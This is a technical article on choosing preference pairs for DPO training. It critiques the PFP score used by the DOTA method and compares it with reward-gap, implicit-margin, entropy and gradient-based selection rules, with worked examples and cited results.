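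Once the weight is set aside, pairs can differ only in the size of the gradient of the log-ratio. PFP is the value of the log-ratio, which doesn't determine the size of its gradient.

The simplest counterexample uses answers of one token each. Suppose the model has a freely adjustable number $z_k$, called a logit, for each token $k$ in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The sum in the denominator cancels in the log-ratio of two tokens:

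$$\log \frac{p_-}{p_+} = z_- - z_+.$$

The gradient with respect to the logits has one entry of $+1$, one entry of $-1$, and zeros elsewhere. Its size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is $\sqrt{2}$. PFP is 4.5 if the rejected token has a probability of 0.9 and the chosen one 0.01, and −4.5 if the probabilities are reversed, but the gradient has the same size in both cases.

The result extends to the last layer of a real model, where the logits are not free parameters. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) writes each logit as the inner product of a vector for the token and a hidden vector $h$ that the network computes from the text so far. For one-token answers, the log-ratio is then $(W_- - W_+) \cdot h$, where $W_-$ and $W_+$ are the two token vectors. Its gradient with respect to $h$ is $W_- - W_+$, and its gradient with respect to the two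 token vectors has size $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $h$, so neither contains the tokens' probabilities.

For longer answers, the size of the gradient does depend on the probabilities, but not in a way that matches PFP. Suppose two answers differ from the first token on, and each then continues with 100 choices between two tokens, with separate free logits for every choice. Each of these later tokens adds $2(1-p)^2$ to the squared size of the gradient, where $p$ is the token's probability. That is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.02 for one with probability 0.9. The next table compares three pairs, assuming the two first tokens are equally likely.

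| Token probability, chosen answer | Token probability, rejected answer | PFP | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 58.8 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −58.8 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.1 |

The pair with a PFP of zero has the largest gradient. Unlikely tokens in either answer increase the gradient, but PFP adds the surprise of the chosen answer and subtracts the surprise of the rejected one.

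The first two rows point to an objection that applies to any network. If the reward model had preferred the other answer, the gradient of the log-ratio would point in the opposite direction and have the same size, while PFP would change sign. A score that depends on the labels cannot always rise with a quantity that doesn't depend on them. (*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the chosen and rejected answers contribute gradients of different sizes, but exchanging the labels leaves the size of the combined gradient unchanged as long as the weight is 1/2.)

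*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) has a similar gap in its argument. It also writes the size of the gradient as the weight times the size of the margin's gradient, but then argues from the weight alone, as if the other factor were equal for all pairs. The weight in its method does at least vary, because the method computes margins using both a model that has already gone through preference training and an earlier copy of that model.

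### What can still be said for PFP

PFP is therefore a heuristic for finding pairs that the target model ranks wrongly. Looking for such pairs is reasonable because they leave more room for improvement. Suppose each answer is one token, and the chosen token has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.7. Training can raise the chosen token's probability by up to 0.8, but by at most 0.3 if the two values are swapped. A single small step on free logits changes the difference between the two probabilities by the same amount in both cases, so the advantage of the wrongly ranked pair appears only over many steps.

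PFP is also better justified for losses that don't use a reference model. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the margin as the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The weight is then $\sigma(\text{PFP})$, which rises with PFP, as Zhang and colleagues want, from nearly 0 for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin to nearly 1 for pairs it ranks badly wrong. The other factor in the gradient still varies in size. Standard DPO subtracts the reference model's log-ratio, so its weight depends instead on how much the ranking has changed since the last refresh. It initially gives the same weight to a pair with a PFP of 35 and one with −35.

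*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* derives a formula for the change in an answer's DPO score after one training step, and the formula supports the same conclusion. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to a squared gradient times a gap, which is the answer's true probability of winning a comparison minus the probability implied by the target and reference models. Right after a refresh, the implied probability is 1/2, so an answer that should win 88 percent of the time has a gap of 0.38, whether the target model assigns it a high or low probability.

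The practical case for PFP is that, in the DOTA experiments, models trained on the pairs with the highest PFP did better than models trained on random pairs. A score can be useful even if its derivation fails. But there is evidence from outside those experiments that giving higher scores to pairs with likely rejected answers, as PFP does, can be a mistake.

Cai and colleagues trained models on pairs that combined a correct answer from a stronger model with an incorrect answer from various sources. To train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, they sampled eight candidate answers per question from each source and chose the rejected answer in three ways: favouring low probability under the reference model, favouring high probability, or at random. They kept a question only if the three selected answers passed the same fraction of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens.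 For every source, the low-probability answers produced the best model. When the rejected answers came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model trained on low-probability answers solved 63.14 percent of the test problems, compared with 61.88 percent for the one trained on high-probability answers.

The correct answer to each question was the same in all three versions, and the reference model was the target model's starting point. PFP would therefore have tended to favour the high-probability wrong answers, which did worse. Cai and colleagues suggest that a likely wrong answer is often nearly correct. If the task is to return the maximum of a list, a program that returns the larger of zero and the maximum shares most of its logic with the correct program, so it provides little contrast. A program that returns the minimum is a clearer example of what to avoid.

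Unlike DOTA, the experiment measured probability per token, took its correct answers from another model, and compared different rejected answers to the same question. A bandit compares different groups of questions, and a group with a high average PFP may be useful because it covers a topic the model handles badly. Still, the experiment directly tests one half of PFP, and its result goes against the assumption that a rejected answer makes a better training example when the model gives it a high probability.

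Favouring hard pairs at all is also risky. Gao, Li and colleagues introduced Selective DPO, which removes overly difficult examples from the training data. It improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary DPO. They found that the difficulty a model can handle depends on its capacity. PFP has no upper limit, so a pair that is too hard for the target model, or one that the reward model has mislabelled, can receive a very high score.

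### Long answers

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability falls with every additional token. Suppose that each token lowers the log-probability by 0.5 nats on average (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). A chosen answer of 250 tokens then has a log-probability of −125, and a rejected answer of 180 tokens has −90. PFP is $-90 - (-125) = 35$. If the reward model scores the shorter answer higher, PFP is −35. Both answers have the same average log-probability per token, so the score comes entirely from the difference in length.

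A pair of 215-token answers would reach the same score only if the rejected answer were more probable by about 0.16 nats per token. Differences in length can therefore easily outweigh the differences in confidence that PFP is supposed to detect. *ξ-DPO* (2026) illustrates a related problem with absolute gaps using the reward pairs (−1, −3) and (−10, −30), whose gaps are 2 and 20 even though the values are in the same ratio. Likewise, if both answers double in length and each keeps its average log-probability per token, their PFP doubles.

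Zhang and colleagues leave out length normalization on purpose. They connect PFP to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. PFP can be written as

$$\text{PFP} = |y^+| \log \text{PPL}(y^+) - |y^-| \log \text{PPL}(y^-),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and PPL is its perplexity. In their view, averaging over tokens suits instruction tuning, where the model learns to predict the next token. Preference training compares whole answers, so they want a score that adds up the evidence over the whole answer and isn't diluted by averaging. They offer this as an argument, with no comparison between normalized and unnormalized scores.

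DPO uses whole-answer probabilities, but it compares them with those of the reference model. When the two models are close, most of the 0.5 nats per token cancels and only the change since the last refresh remains. That change can still depend on length. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 250-token answer gains 2.5 and a 180-token answer gains 1.8. PFP leaves out the reference model, so the full 0.5 nats per token stays in the score, and the argument for whole-answer scoring in DPO doesn't apply. Qi and colleagues found that their selection method also worked without length normalization, but it subtracts a reference model's log-probabilities, so their result is weak evidence about a score without such a correction.

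Averaging over a cluster doesn't remove the effect of length. The target model samples both answers in the same way, so if the reward model's choice were unrelated to their probabilities, the expected PFP would be zero. A cluster gets a high average only if the reward model tends to choose the less probable answer, which is often the longer one. Suppose the answers in every pair differ by 70 tokens, and each extra token lowers the log-probability by 0.5 nats. A cluster where the reward model prefers the longer answer in 70 percent of pairs then has an average PFP of 14, while a cluster where it does so in half the pairs averages 0. A bandit that maximizes PFP would favour the first cluster, even if the target model would learn no more from it than from the second.

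This matters because reward models and language models acting as judges often favour longer answers. Evaluators already correct for this. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results, and Cai and colleagues matched their candidates by length. If DOTA's reward model also favours longer answers, PFP would steer the bandit towards the questions where that bias is strongest, and the trained model could become more verbose. A judge that prefers long answers might then count the verbosity as an improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a judge may share the reward model's biases, but their main open-ended scores include no correction for length.

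Length is unlikely to explain all of DOTA's gains, since they also appear on benchmarks with fixed answers, where length alone earns no credit. DOTA's usual clusters also did clearly better on those benchmarks than clusters based on answer length. A clearer test would repeat the selection with PFP divided by length, or with pairs whose two answers are nearly equal in length, and record the length of the trained model's answers.

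The dependence on length can also hide serious mistakes. Suppose the target model answers a dangerous request twice, once with a refusal of 40 tokens at 0.2 nats per token and once with a harmful answer of 300 tokens at 0.5 nats per token. The reward model correctly chooses the refusal. The log-probabilities are −8 and −150, so PFP is −142, one of the lowest scores a pair is likely to get. The score would be the same even if the model gave a harmful answer nine times out of ten. It can word harmful answers in a vast number of ways, so each wording has a tiny probability, while refusals tend to be short and formulaic. PFP compares the probabilities of two specific texts, which can be a poor guide to how often the model refuses or gives a harmful answer. The harmlessness questions in HH-RLHF could well produce pairs like this.

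### How often to refresh the reference model

The refresh threshold of 3.16 is strict for answers of ordinary length. If both answers have 200 tokens, training reaches the threshold when it raises the chosen answer's log-probability by about 0.008 nats per token and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. A rule that any single pair can trigger would probably cause frequent refreshes. Zhang and colleagues give a different criterion when they describe their experiments, the KL divergence, which measures the average difference between the two models' distributions. An average can stay below a limit while individual pairs exceed it, so this criterion does not guarantee the bounds of 0.42 and 0.58 for every pair.

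To test the refresh rule, they compared it with a simpler schedule that refreshes the reference model at the end of each training epoch (a full pass over the training pairs). The results are accuracies in percent.

| Target model | Objective, once per epoch | Objective, DOTA's rule | Open-ended, once per epoch | Open-ended, DOTA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.71 | 42.79 | 61.67 | 61.88 |
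| Qwen-3-4B | 52.73 | 52.60 | 72.79 | 73.00 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 45.76 | 45.57 | 72.70 | 72.93 |

DOTA's rule scores about 0.2 points higher on open-ended tasks, while the simpler schedule does slightly better on objective tasks for both Qwen models. These small differences give developers good reason to refresh once per epoch instead of monitoring the drift.

The ablation hardly tests PFP, though Zhang and colleagues take the stable accuracy as evidence that PFP is robust. They reason that refreshing less often lets the models drift further apart, which should make the approximation behind PFP worse. But the score doesn't contain the reference model, and DOTA computes it before training starts, when the weight is 1/2 under either schedule. Later drift affects how strongly each pair contributes to training, but not the scores DOTA used to select those pairs. The weak point of the derivation,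 the step from the gradient to the log-ratio, is also the same under both schedules.

They also varied $c$ and got the best accuracy at 1/2. In their formula, a larger $c$ lowers the threshold and makes refreshes more frequent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is about 7.9 for $c = 0.1$ and 1.3 for $c = 0.9$. They explain their result with the reverse claim, that a large $c$ raises the threshold and makes refreshes rarer. Anyone implementing the rule who wants fewer refreshes should therefore choose a smaller $c$.

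Refreshing can improve training for reasons unrelated to PFP. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested it in offline DPO by replacing the normally fixed reference model with the current target model at intervals between 32 and 1,024 steps. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, refreshing every 512 steps gave statistically significant improvements over a fixed reference on both dialogue and summarization datasets. As the margin grows, the weight approaches zero and the loss flattens, which may make it hard for training to reverse an early fall in the probability of chosen answers. A refresh brings the weight back to 1/2. These results are compatible with DOTA's because the baseline here never refreshes, while both of DOTA's schedules do. Regular refreshes may therefore help even if their exact timing matters little.

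### PFP with the IPO and SLiC losses

Zhang and colleagues extend PFP to two other losses for preference pairs. Identity preference optimization (IPO) penalizes the squared difference between a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, and the change in the log-ratio since the last refresh. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), in the version they use, penalizes a pair only when its implicit reward margin is below 1. For both losses, the gradient is again a factor times the gradient of the log-ratio.

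| Loss | Factor that varies between pairs | Right after a refresh | At a drift of up to 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| IPO | $\tfrac{1}{2} - m$ | 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| SLiC | 1 if $m < 1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

Here $m$ is the implicit reward margin, and the table omits constants that are the same for all pairs.

For SLiC, the factor is constant, because with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin reaches 1 only at a drift of 10. For IPO, it varies more than fourfold at the DPO threshold. Zhang and colleagues assume a limit half as large for IPO, but even then the factor ranges from 0.34 to 0.66, which is hard to call nearly constant. As with DPO, the factor doesn't vary when DOTA scores the pairs. The exact losses can't be used to rank them either, because with $\beta = 0.1$ every pair has an IPO loss of 25 and a SLiC loss of 1.

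The counterexample applies to these losses too. Razin and colleagues write DPO, IPO and SLiC as functions of the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so the gradient of each loss is a scalar times the gradient of that difference. For one-token answers with free logits, the gradient of the difference has size $\sqrt{2}$, whatever the loss or the probabilities. PFP is therefore the same heuristic for all three losses, with the same dependence on length.

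Zhang and colleagues tested both extensions on Llama-3-8B, selecting 30 percent of the questions. They report that DOTA outperformed all the baselines with online IPO and with online SLiC, but they show the results only in a chart without printed values, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The experiment suggests that DOTA's gains don't depend on the exact form of the DPO loss. But it covers only one target model and can't separate the contribution of PFP from that of the clusters and the bandit.

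## Scores taken from reward models, margins and uncertainty

A bandit can maximize any number that a developer computes from a preference pair. DOTA would work much the same way if it ranked its clusters by reward-model scores, the gap between two scores, or the target model's uncertainty. Each of these measures avoids some of PFP's problems but introduces others. Published selection methods also differ in which pairs they keep, and two methods may choose opposite ends of the same scale.

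### Raw scores and comparisons between questions

The simplest alternative is the reward-model score $r(x,y)$, averaged over all the answers from a cluster. A high average suggests that the target model already answers those questions well, which is a reason to train on others. OPTune, another selection method, concentrates on questions with low average scores, which the model probably answers badly.

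Both rules compare scores for different questions, and the usual way of training a reward model doesn't guarantee that such comparisons mean anything. Take any function $c$ of the question alone and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

so every Bradley–Terry preference probability stays the same, and so does the training loss. Suppose a reward model gives two answers about cooking 9 and 7, and two answers about tax law 1 and −1. A model that gives the tax answers 11 and 9 instead would fit the preference data equally well. A bandit that maximizes raw scores would pick cooking with the first model and tax law with the second. The reward gap is 2 for both questions under both models.

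The offsets $c(x)$ in a trained network could still carry information, even though the loss doesn't fix them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 questions from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each question for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all the answers with each of six open reward models and kept the top 30 percent. The kept answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, while a random selection would average 2.83. They then estimated each question's mean score from separate reference answers and subtracted it. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking of answers to the same question, but it lowered the average rating of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The answers that entered the selection averaged 2.65 to 2.92, and the ones they replaced averaged 3.15 to 3.31.

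The two largest drops, 0.33 and 0.26 points, came from Skywork reward models, the family that DOTA's reward model belongs to. Both had learned from preference pairs, with a training loss that does not determine the offsets. These networks presumably learn general signs of a good or bad answer that carry over from one question to another. Differences between questions account for 26 percent of the variance in the HelpSteer ratings, and subtracting each question's mean removes the part of the score that reflects those differences. On a test of instruction following, the share of kept answers that obeyed every instruction also fell, by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, quality fell for five of the six reward models.

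Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without a target for each question's mean rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the target correctly ordered 76.1 percent of pairs of answers to the same question, compared with 75.3 percent for the version with it. But the answers it selected from the whole pool had ratings 0.12 points lower. Common reward-model benchmarks compare only answers to the same question, so they are unreliable for choosing a model to select answers from a whole pool.

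*Poolwise* measures the quality of the selected answers, not how much a language model learns from them. Two excellent answers make a poor preference pair. A developer could use raw scores to find questions the target model answers badly, but would not know whether its answers to each one differ enough to be worth comparing.

### The reward gap

The reward gap, $\Delta r = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, measures this difference directly, and the offset cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a given gap implies the same probability that the chosen answer would win a comparison, whatever the question. That probability is 55 percent for a gap of 0.2 and 95 percent for a gap of 3. Keeping only pairs with large gaps therefore removes those whose labels are nearly random.

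Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the gap while keeping the questions the same. They sampled 200 answers per question and picked seven: the best, the worst, and the ones closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs. The table gives four of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

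| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1 standard deviation above | 34.63% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | at the mean | 47.81% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2 standard deviations below | 48.18% |
| best of 200 | worst of 200 | 43.11% |

Widening the gap from one standard deviation to two added 13 points, but widening it further to four added almost nothing. Training on the most extreme pairs gave worse results despite the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

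Such extremes are rare when the target model writes only two answers per question, as in DOTA. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap is smaller than one standard deviation in about 52 percent of pairs and larger than four standard deviations in about 0.5 percent. Selecting by reward gap would then mainly help by avoiding near-ties.

The spread of scores also differs between questions. Xiao and colleagues plot scores from a Skywork reward model for two questions, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 5.4, so two random answers would differ by about 4.2 points on average for the first question and 6.1 for the second. A bandit that maximizes the gap favours questions with a wide spread. This seems sensible, because the target model can already answer such questions well but doesn't do so reliably.

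Zhang and colleagues object that the reward gap does not account for the state of the target model. A pair with a clear gap is of little use if the model has already learned to prefer the chosen answer. This objection is strong for a fixed dataset, whose rejected answers may be ones the target model would never generate, but weaker in an online loop, because the target model has just generated the rejected answer.

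### Implicit reward margins, large or small

The implicit reward margin from the DPO loss, $m = s_\theta(x,y^+) - s_\theta(x,y^-)$, depends on the model's state because it measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Every margin is zero right after the reference model is refreshed, so selection by margin needs an older reference model or a separate pair of models.

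Zhang and colleagues, who use *SeRA* (2024) as a baseline, describe it as keeping pairs with large implicit margins. In their test on Llama-3-8B, keeping the top 30 percent of pairs by margin gave an objective average of 39.58 and an open-ended average of 58.32, compared with 39.25 and 57.21 for uniform selection. In describing the baseline, they don't say which reference model they used to compute the margins. If it was the freshly copied one, all pairs would have tied and the choice among them would have been arbitrary, so the small gain is weak evidence against selecting for large margins.

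Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, give a theoretical reason to prefer pairs with large margins. They model each label as determined by the true difference in reward plus a random error. Some errors are large enough to reverse the label, and a model fitted to contradictory labels learns weaker preferences than the true ones. In the extreme case, the labels are random and the model learns no preference. Errors rarely reverse a large difference, so selecting pairs with large margins counteracts this weakening.

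Their method starts by training a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data. The small model's probabilities before and after this training give an implicit margin for every pair, and a separate reward model gives the reward gap. The method cuts off extreme values of each quantity, rescales the rest to a number between 0 and 1, and treats the results $p_1$ and $p_2$ as probabilities that the label is correct. The combined score is

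$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

A pair with 0.9 from one source and 0.2 from the other gets a combined score of 0.69, while a pair with 0.7 from both gets 0.84, so moderate agreement scores higher than a strong signal that the other source contradicts. Such contradictions are common. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers to varied instructions, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and reward gaps, and some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative reward gaps.

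Llama, Mistral and Qwen models trained on 10 percent of UltraFeedback, selected in this way, scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than when trained on the whole dataset. In iterative DPO, keeping 25 percent of the new pairs improved the result by roughly 3 points. In Zhang and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B, the method beat uniform selection by 2.3 points on objective tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones.

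Qi and colleagues rank pairs by implicit margin in the opposite order. They took margins from a Llama-3 model trained with iterative DPO and kept the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest values. Negative margins rank first, so the selection begins with pairs where preference training had moved the model towards the rejected answer. They then trained a different model, Tülu 3, on the selected pairs and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

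| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random, 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 17.46% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 16.69% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.09% | 18.74% |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest margins beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 points on every dataset. Selective DPO, which removes overly difficult examples, comes closest to the opposite rule because it favours pairs with a large margin. It never beat random selection here, but with a 10 percent budget it also has to discard most of the easier pairs.

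### Whether the two rules can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement disappears once the reward gap and the implicit margin are kept apart. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the two are equal for a model that has reached the optimum of the DPO objective. A pair with a large reward gap and a small implicit margin is therefore one where the model still has far to go. They combine the two into a score called alignment potential:

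$$M_{AP} = |\Delta r| - |m|.$$

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models trained on the 40 percent of pairs with the highest alignment potential did better than models trained on pairs selected by either quantity alone.

The absolute value around $m$ protects against wrong labels. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scores an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's margin is −5.5, in favour of the correct answer. Simple subtraction gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that version of the score, so a wrongly labelled pair would rank near the top. With the absolute value, alignment potential is only 0.7, below its average of 1.3. When they had GPT-4 check the labels, it agreed more often with the labels of pairs selected using absolute values. Qi and colleagues' method lacks this protection because it ranks the most negative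 margins first.

But alignment potential only partly resolves the dispute. It gives high scores to pairs with large reward gaps and small implicit margins, whereas *Less is More* selects pairs where both are large. Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues each selected 10 percent of UltraFeedback, with opposite preferences about the implicit margin, and both matched or beat training on the whole dataset.

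Label noise could explain why selecting large margins and selecting small margins both succeed. Partway through DPO training, a pair with a margin of 0 has a gradient weight of 0.5, and a pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12. If a label is correct with probability $q$, the average push in the right direction is proportional to $2q - 1$ times the weight, other things being equal. With 95 percent of the labels correct, the large-margin pair contributes 0.9 × 0.12, or about 0.11. The small-margin pair contributes 0.10 if 60 percent of such labels are correct, and 0.30 if 80 percent are. Small margins are therefore the better choice unless the dataset is noisy.

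Another result from Qi and colleagues fits this explanation. Reward models trained on the 5 percent of SHP pairs with the smallest margins scored 62.8 percent on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy. The score rose to 70.6 percent when they were trained on the smallest 10 percent, and to 71.1 percent with the smallest 15 percent. The pairs with the very smallest margins may include many wrong labels, but halving the data would probably lower the score anyway. A better test would add known amounts of label noise to a single dataset and compare both rules at each level.

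Labels in an online loop are noisy too. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the largest gap under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark accuracy. *Less is More*, the alignment-potential experiments and *Finding the Sweet Spot* all favour large reward gaps over small ones, so a large gap is the better-supported choice for a bandit. The case for adding the implicit margin is weaker, because whether a large margin should raise or lower the score may depend on how noisy the labels are.

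### Answer entropy

Entropy measures how widely the target model spreads its probability over possible answers:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The entropy of a model's answers to a question is a sum over every possible text, so a developer has to estimate it from $n$ sampled answers as $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The calculation uses the same stored log-probabilities as PFP and needs no reward model, so wrong labels can't affect it. APL, an active-learning method, uses entropy to choose questions.

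High entropy can mean that the model is uncertain about the answer, or only that the answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the target model has 1,000 equally likely ways to word the same correct answer to one question. Its entropy is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats. On another question, it gives one right answer half the time and one wrong answer half the time, so its entropy is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. A bandit that maximizes entropy would choose the first question, although its answers don't differ in quality. Entropy also grows with answer length. Dividing by length removes that effect, but the score still doesn't distinguish uncertainty about content from variety in wording.

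Qi and colleagues argue for small margins using a different entropy, the uncertainty about which of two answers wins. The chosen answer wins with probability $\sigma(\beta m)$, so this entropy is highest at a margin of zero and falls on both sides. It therefore supports choosing margins near zero, but their method ranks the most negative margins first.

### Gradient-based uncertainty in ActiveDPO

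Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIVEDPO*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, measure uncertainty with gradients. For a question and two unlabelled answers, their score is

$$u(x,y_1,y_2) = \left\| \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y_2) \right\|_{V^{-1}}, \qquad \|v\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top V^{-1} v}.$$

The matrix $V$ records the gradient differences of the pairs selected so far. If gradients have only two components and $V$ starts as the identity matrix, then after nine pairs with a gradient difference of (1, 0), the diagonal entries of $V$ are 10 and 1. Another such pair scores $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, while a pair with a difference of (0, 1) scores 1. The score is therefore higher for pairs unlike those already in the training set. Using it in a bandit would add diversity even without an exploration bonus.

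The score also contains the quantity that PFP was supposed to approximate. If $V$ is the identity matrix, $u$ is exactly the size of the gradient of the answers' log-ratio, up to the constant $\beta$. Unlike PFP, $u$ stays the same if the two answers are swapped.

Lin and colleagues justify the score with a theorem. For a very wide, fully connected network, the error in an estimated reward difference is at most a constant times a scaled version of $u$, plus a small term. They argue that the result extends to transformers.

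In the experiments, each iteration drew 1,000 questions, generated three answers to each, and chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. The models were Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, and the tasks were summarization and long answers to questions. Models trained on the selected pairs generally earned higher reward-model scores than models trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier active-learning methods. One of those methods, APLP, relies partly on differences in estimated reward. It did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. The same reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiments don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

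Lin and colleagues scale all gradients to length 1 before computing the score, but give two incompatible reasons for doing so. They introduce the step by arguing that long answers have smaller gradients, so the raw score would favour short ones. When reporting the results, they argue instead that long answers have larger gradients and would be favoured by the raw score. The second account fits DPO better because DPO's score sums over tokens, and in the simplified model with free logits every extra token increases the size of the gradient. Scaling improved the results on long answers and made little difference for summaries.

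Another experiment supports basing the score on the target model itself. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of topics and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. Qi and colleagues found that three different pairs of models selected almost equally good data, but they always trained the same model on the selected data, so their test can't show whether different target models need different data.

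The score takes a lot of compute because its gradients require a backward pass through the language model for each answer. LoRA (which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights) and a random projection to 8,192 numbers keep storage manageable. Lin and colleagues justify the compute by the high price of human labels. That argument doesn't apply to DOTA, where a reward model supplies the labels cheaply.

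### Four pairs ranked by each score

The invented pairs below show how much the rules can differ. Each cell gives the number for the chosen answer first. The last column comes from an older reference model.

| Question | Reward-model scores | Log-probabilities, target model | Log-probabilities, older reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 9.0, 8.8 | −3, −4 | −3.5, −4 |
| Program repair | 6.0, 1.0 | −60, −50 | −58, −51 |
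| Poem | 5.0, 4.5 | −220, −180 | −226, −184 |
| Dangerous request | 2.0, −6.0 | −8, −150 | −20, −140 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the rules rank the questions as follows. The raw score averages the pair's two scores, and the entropy estimate also uses both answers.

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | Capital (8.9) | Poem (4.75) | Program (3.5) | Dangerous (−2) |
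| Largest reward gap | Dangerous (8) | Program (5) | Poem (0.5) | Capital (0.2) |
| Largest implicit margin | Dangerous (2.2) | Poem (0.2) | Capital (0.05) | Program (−0.3) |
| Smallest implicit margin | Program (−0.3) | Capital (0.05) | Poem (0.2) | Dangerous (2.2) |
| Highest alignment potential | Dangerous (5.8) | Program (4.7) | Poem (0.3) | Capital (0.15) |
| Highest entropy | Poem (200) | Dangerous (79) | Program (55) | Capital (3.5) |
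| Highest PFP | Poem (40) | Program (10) | Capital (−1) | Dangerous (−142) |

The dangerous request has a clear label, but training has already made the refusal much more probable relative to the harmful answer. The program repair also has a large reward gap, but training has moved the model slightly in the wrong direction. This pair is probably the most useful of the four if its label is correct, but harmful if the reward model scored a broken program above a working one. Entropy and PFP both rank the poem first, mainly because its answers are long, even though the two answers are almost equally good.

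Adding 12 to both scores for the dangerous request would move it from last to first by raw score and leave every other ranking unchanged. Alignment potential is sensitive to $\beta$, which scales the implicit margins. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margins are so small next to the reward gaps that alignment potential gives the same order as the reward gap alone. At $\beta = 0.5$, with the same log-probabilities, the dangerous request would have a margin of 11 and an alignment potential of −3, while the program repair would rank first with 3.5. A developer who wants to use alignment potential as a bandit reward therefore has to put the reward gap and the implicit margin on a common scale first.

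## Choosing the next group of questions with an upper confidence bound

Once the clusters are formed and each pair can be scored, DOTA needs a rule for deciding which cluster to draw from next. It uses a modified UCB1. Zhang and colleagues give cluster $j$ a Question Sampling (QS) score of

$$QS_j = \overline{\text{PFP}}_j + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{T_j + 1}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{K}{1 + N},$$

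where $\overline{\text{PFP}}_j$ is the average PFP of the pairs the cluster has produced so far, $T_j$ is the number of times DOTA has picked it, $N$ is the total number of picks, and $K$ is the number of clusters. UCB1 has no 1 in the denominator and no factor $\alpha$. The 1 keeps the bonus finite for a cluster with no picks. The factor $\alpha$ makes the bonus fade as picks accumulate, so that DOTA covers the pool broadly at first and concentrates on the best clusters later.

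The inner loop runs as follows.

1. If the iteration has already produced its quota of pairs, stop and train the target model on them.
2. Otherwise, pick the cluster with the highest QS score.
3. Sample a batch of questions from that cluster.
4. Generate a preference pair from each question.
5. Add the new pairs to the iteration's training set and to the cluster's own record.
6. Average PFP over the cluster's whole record and raise its pick count by one.
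7. Recompute the score of every cluster and return to step 1.

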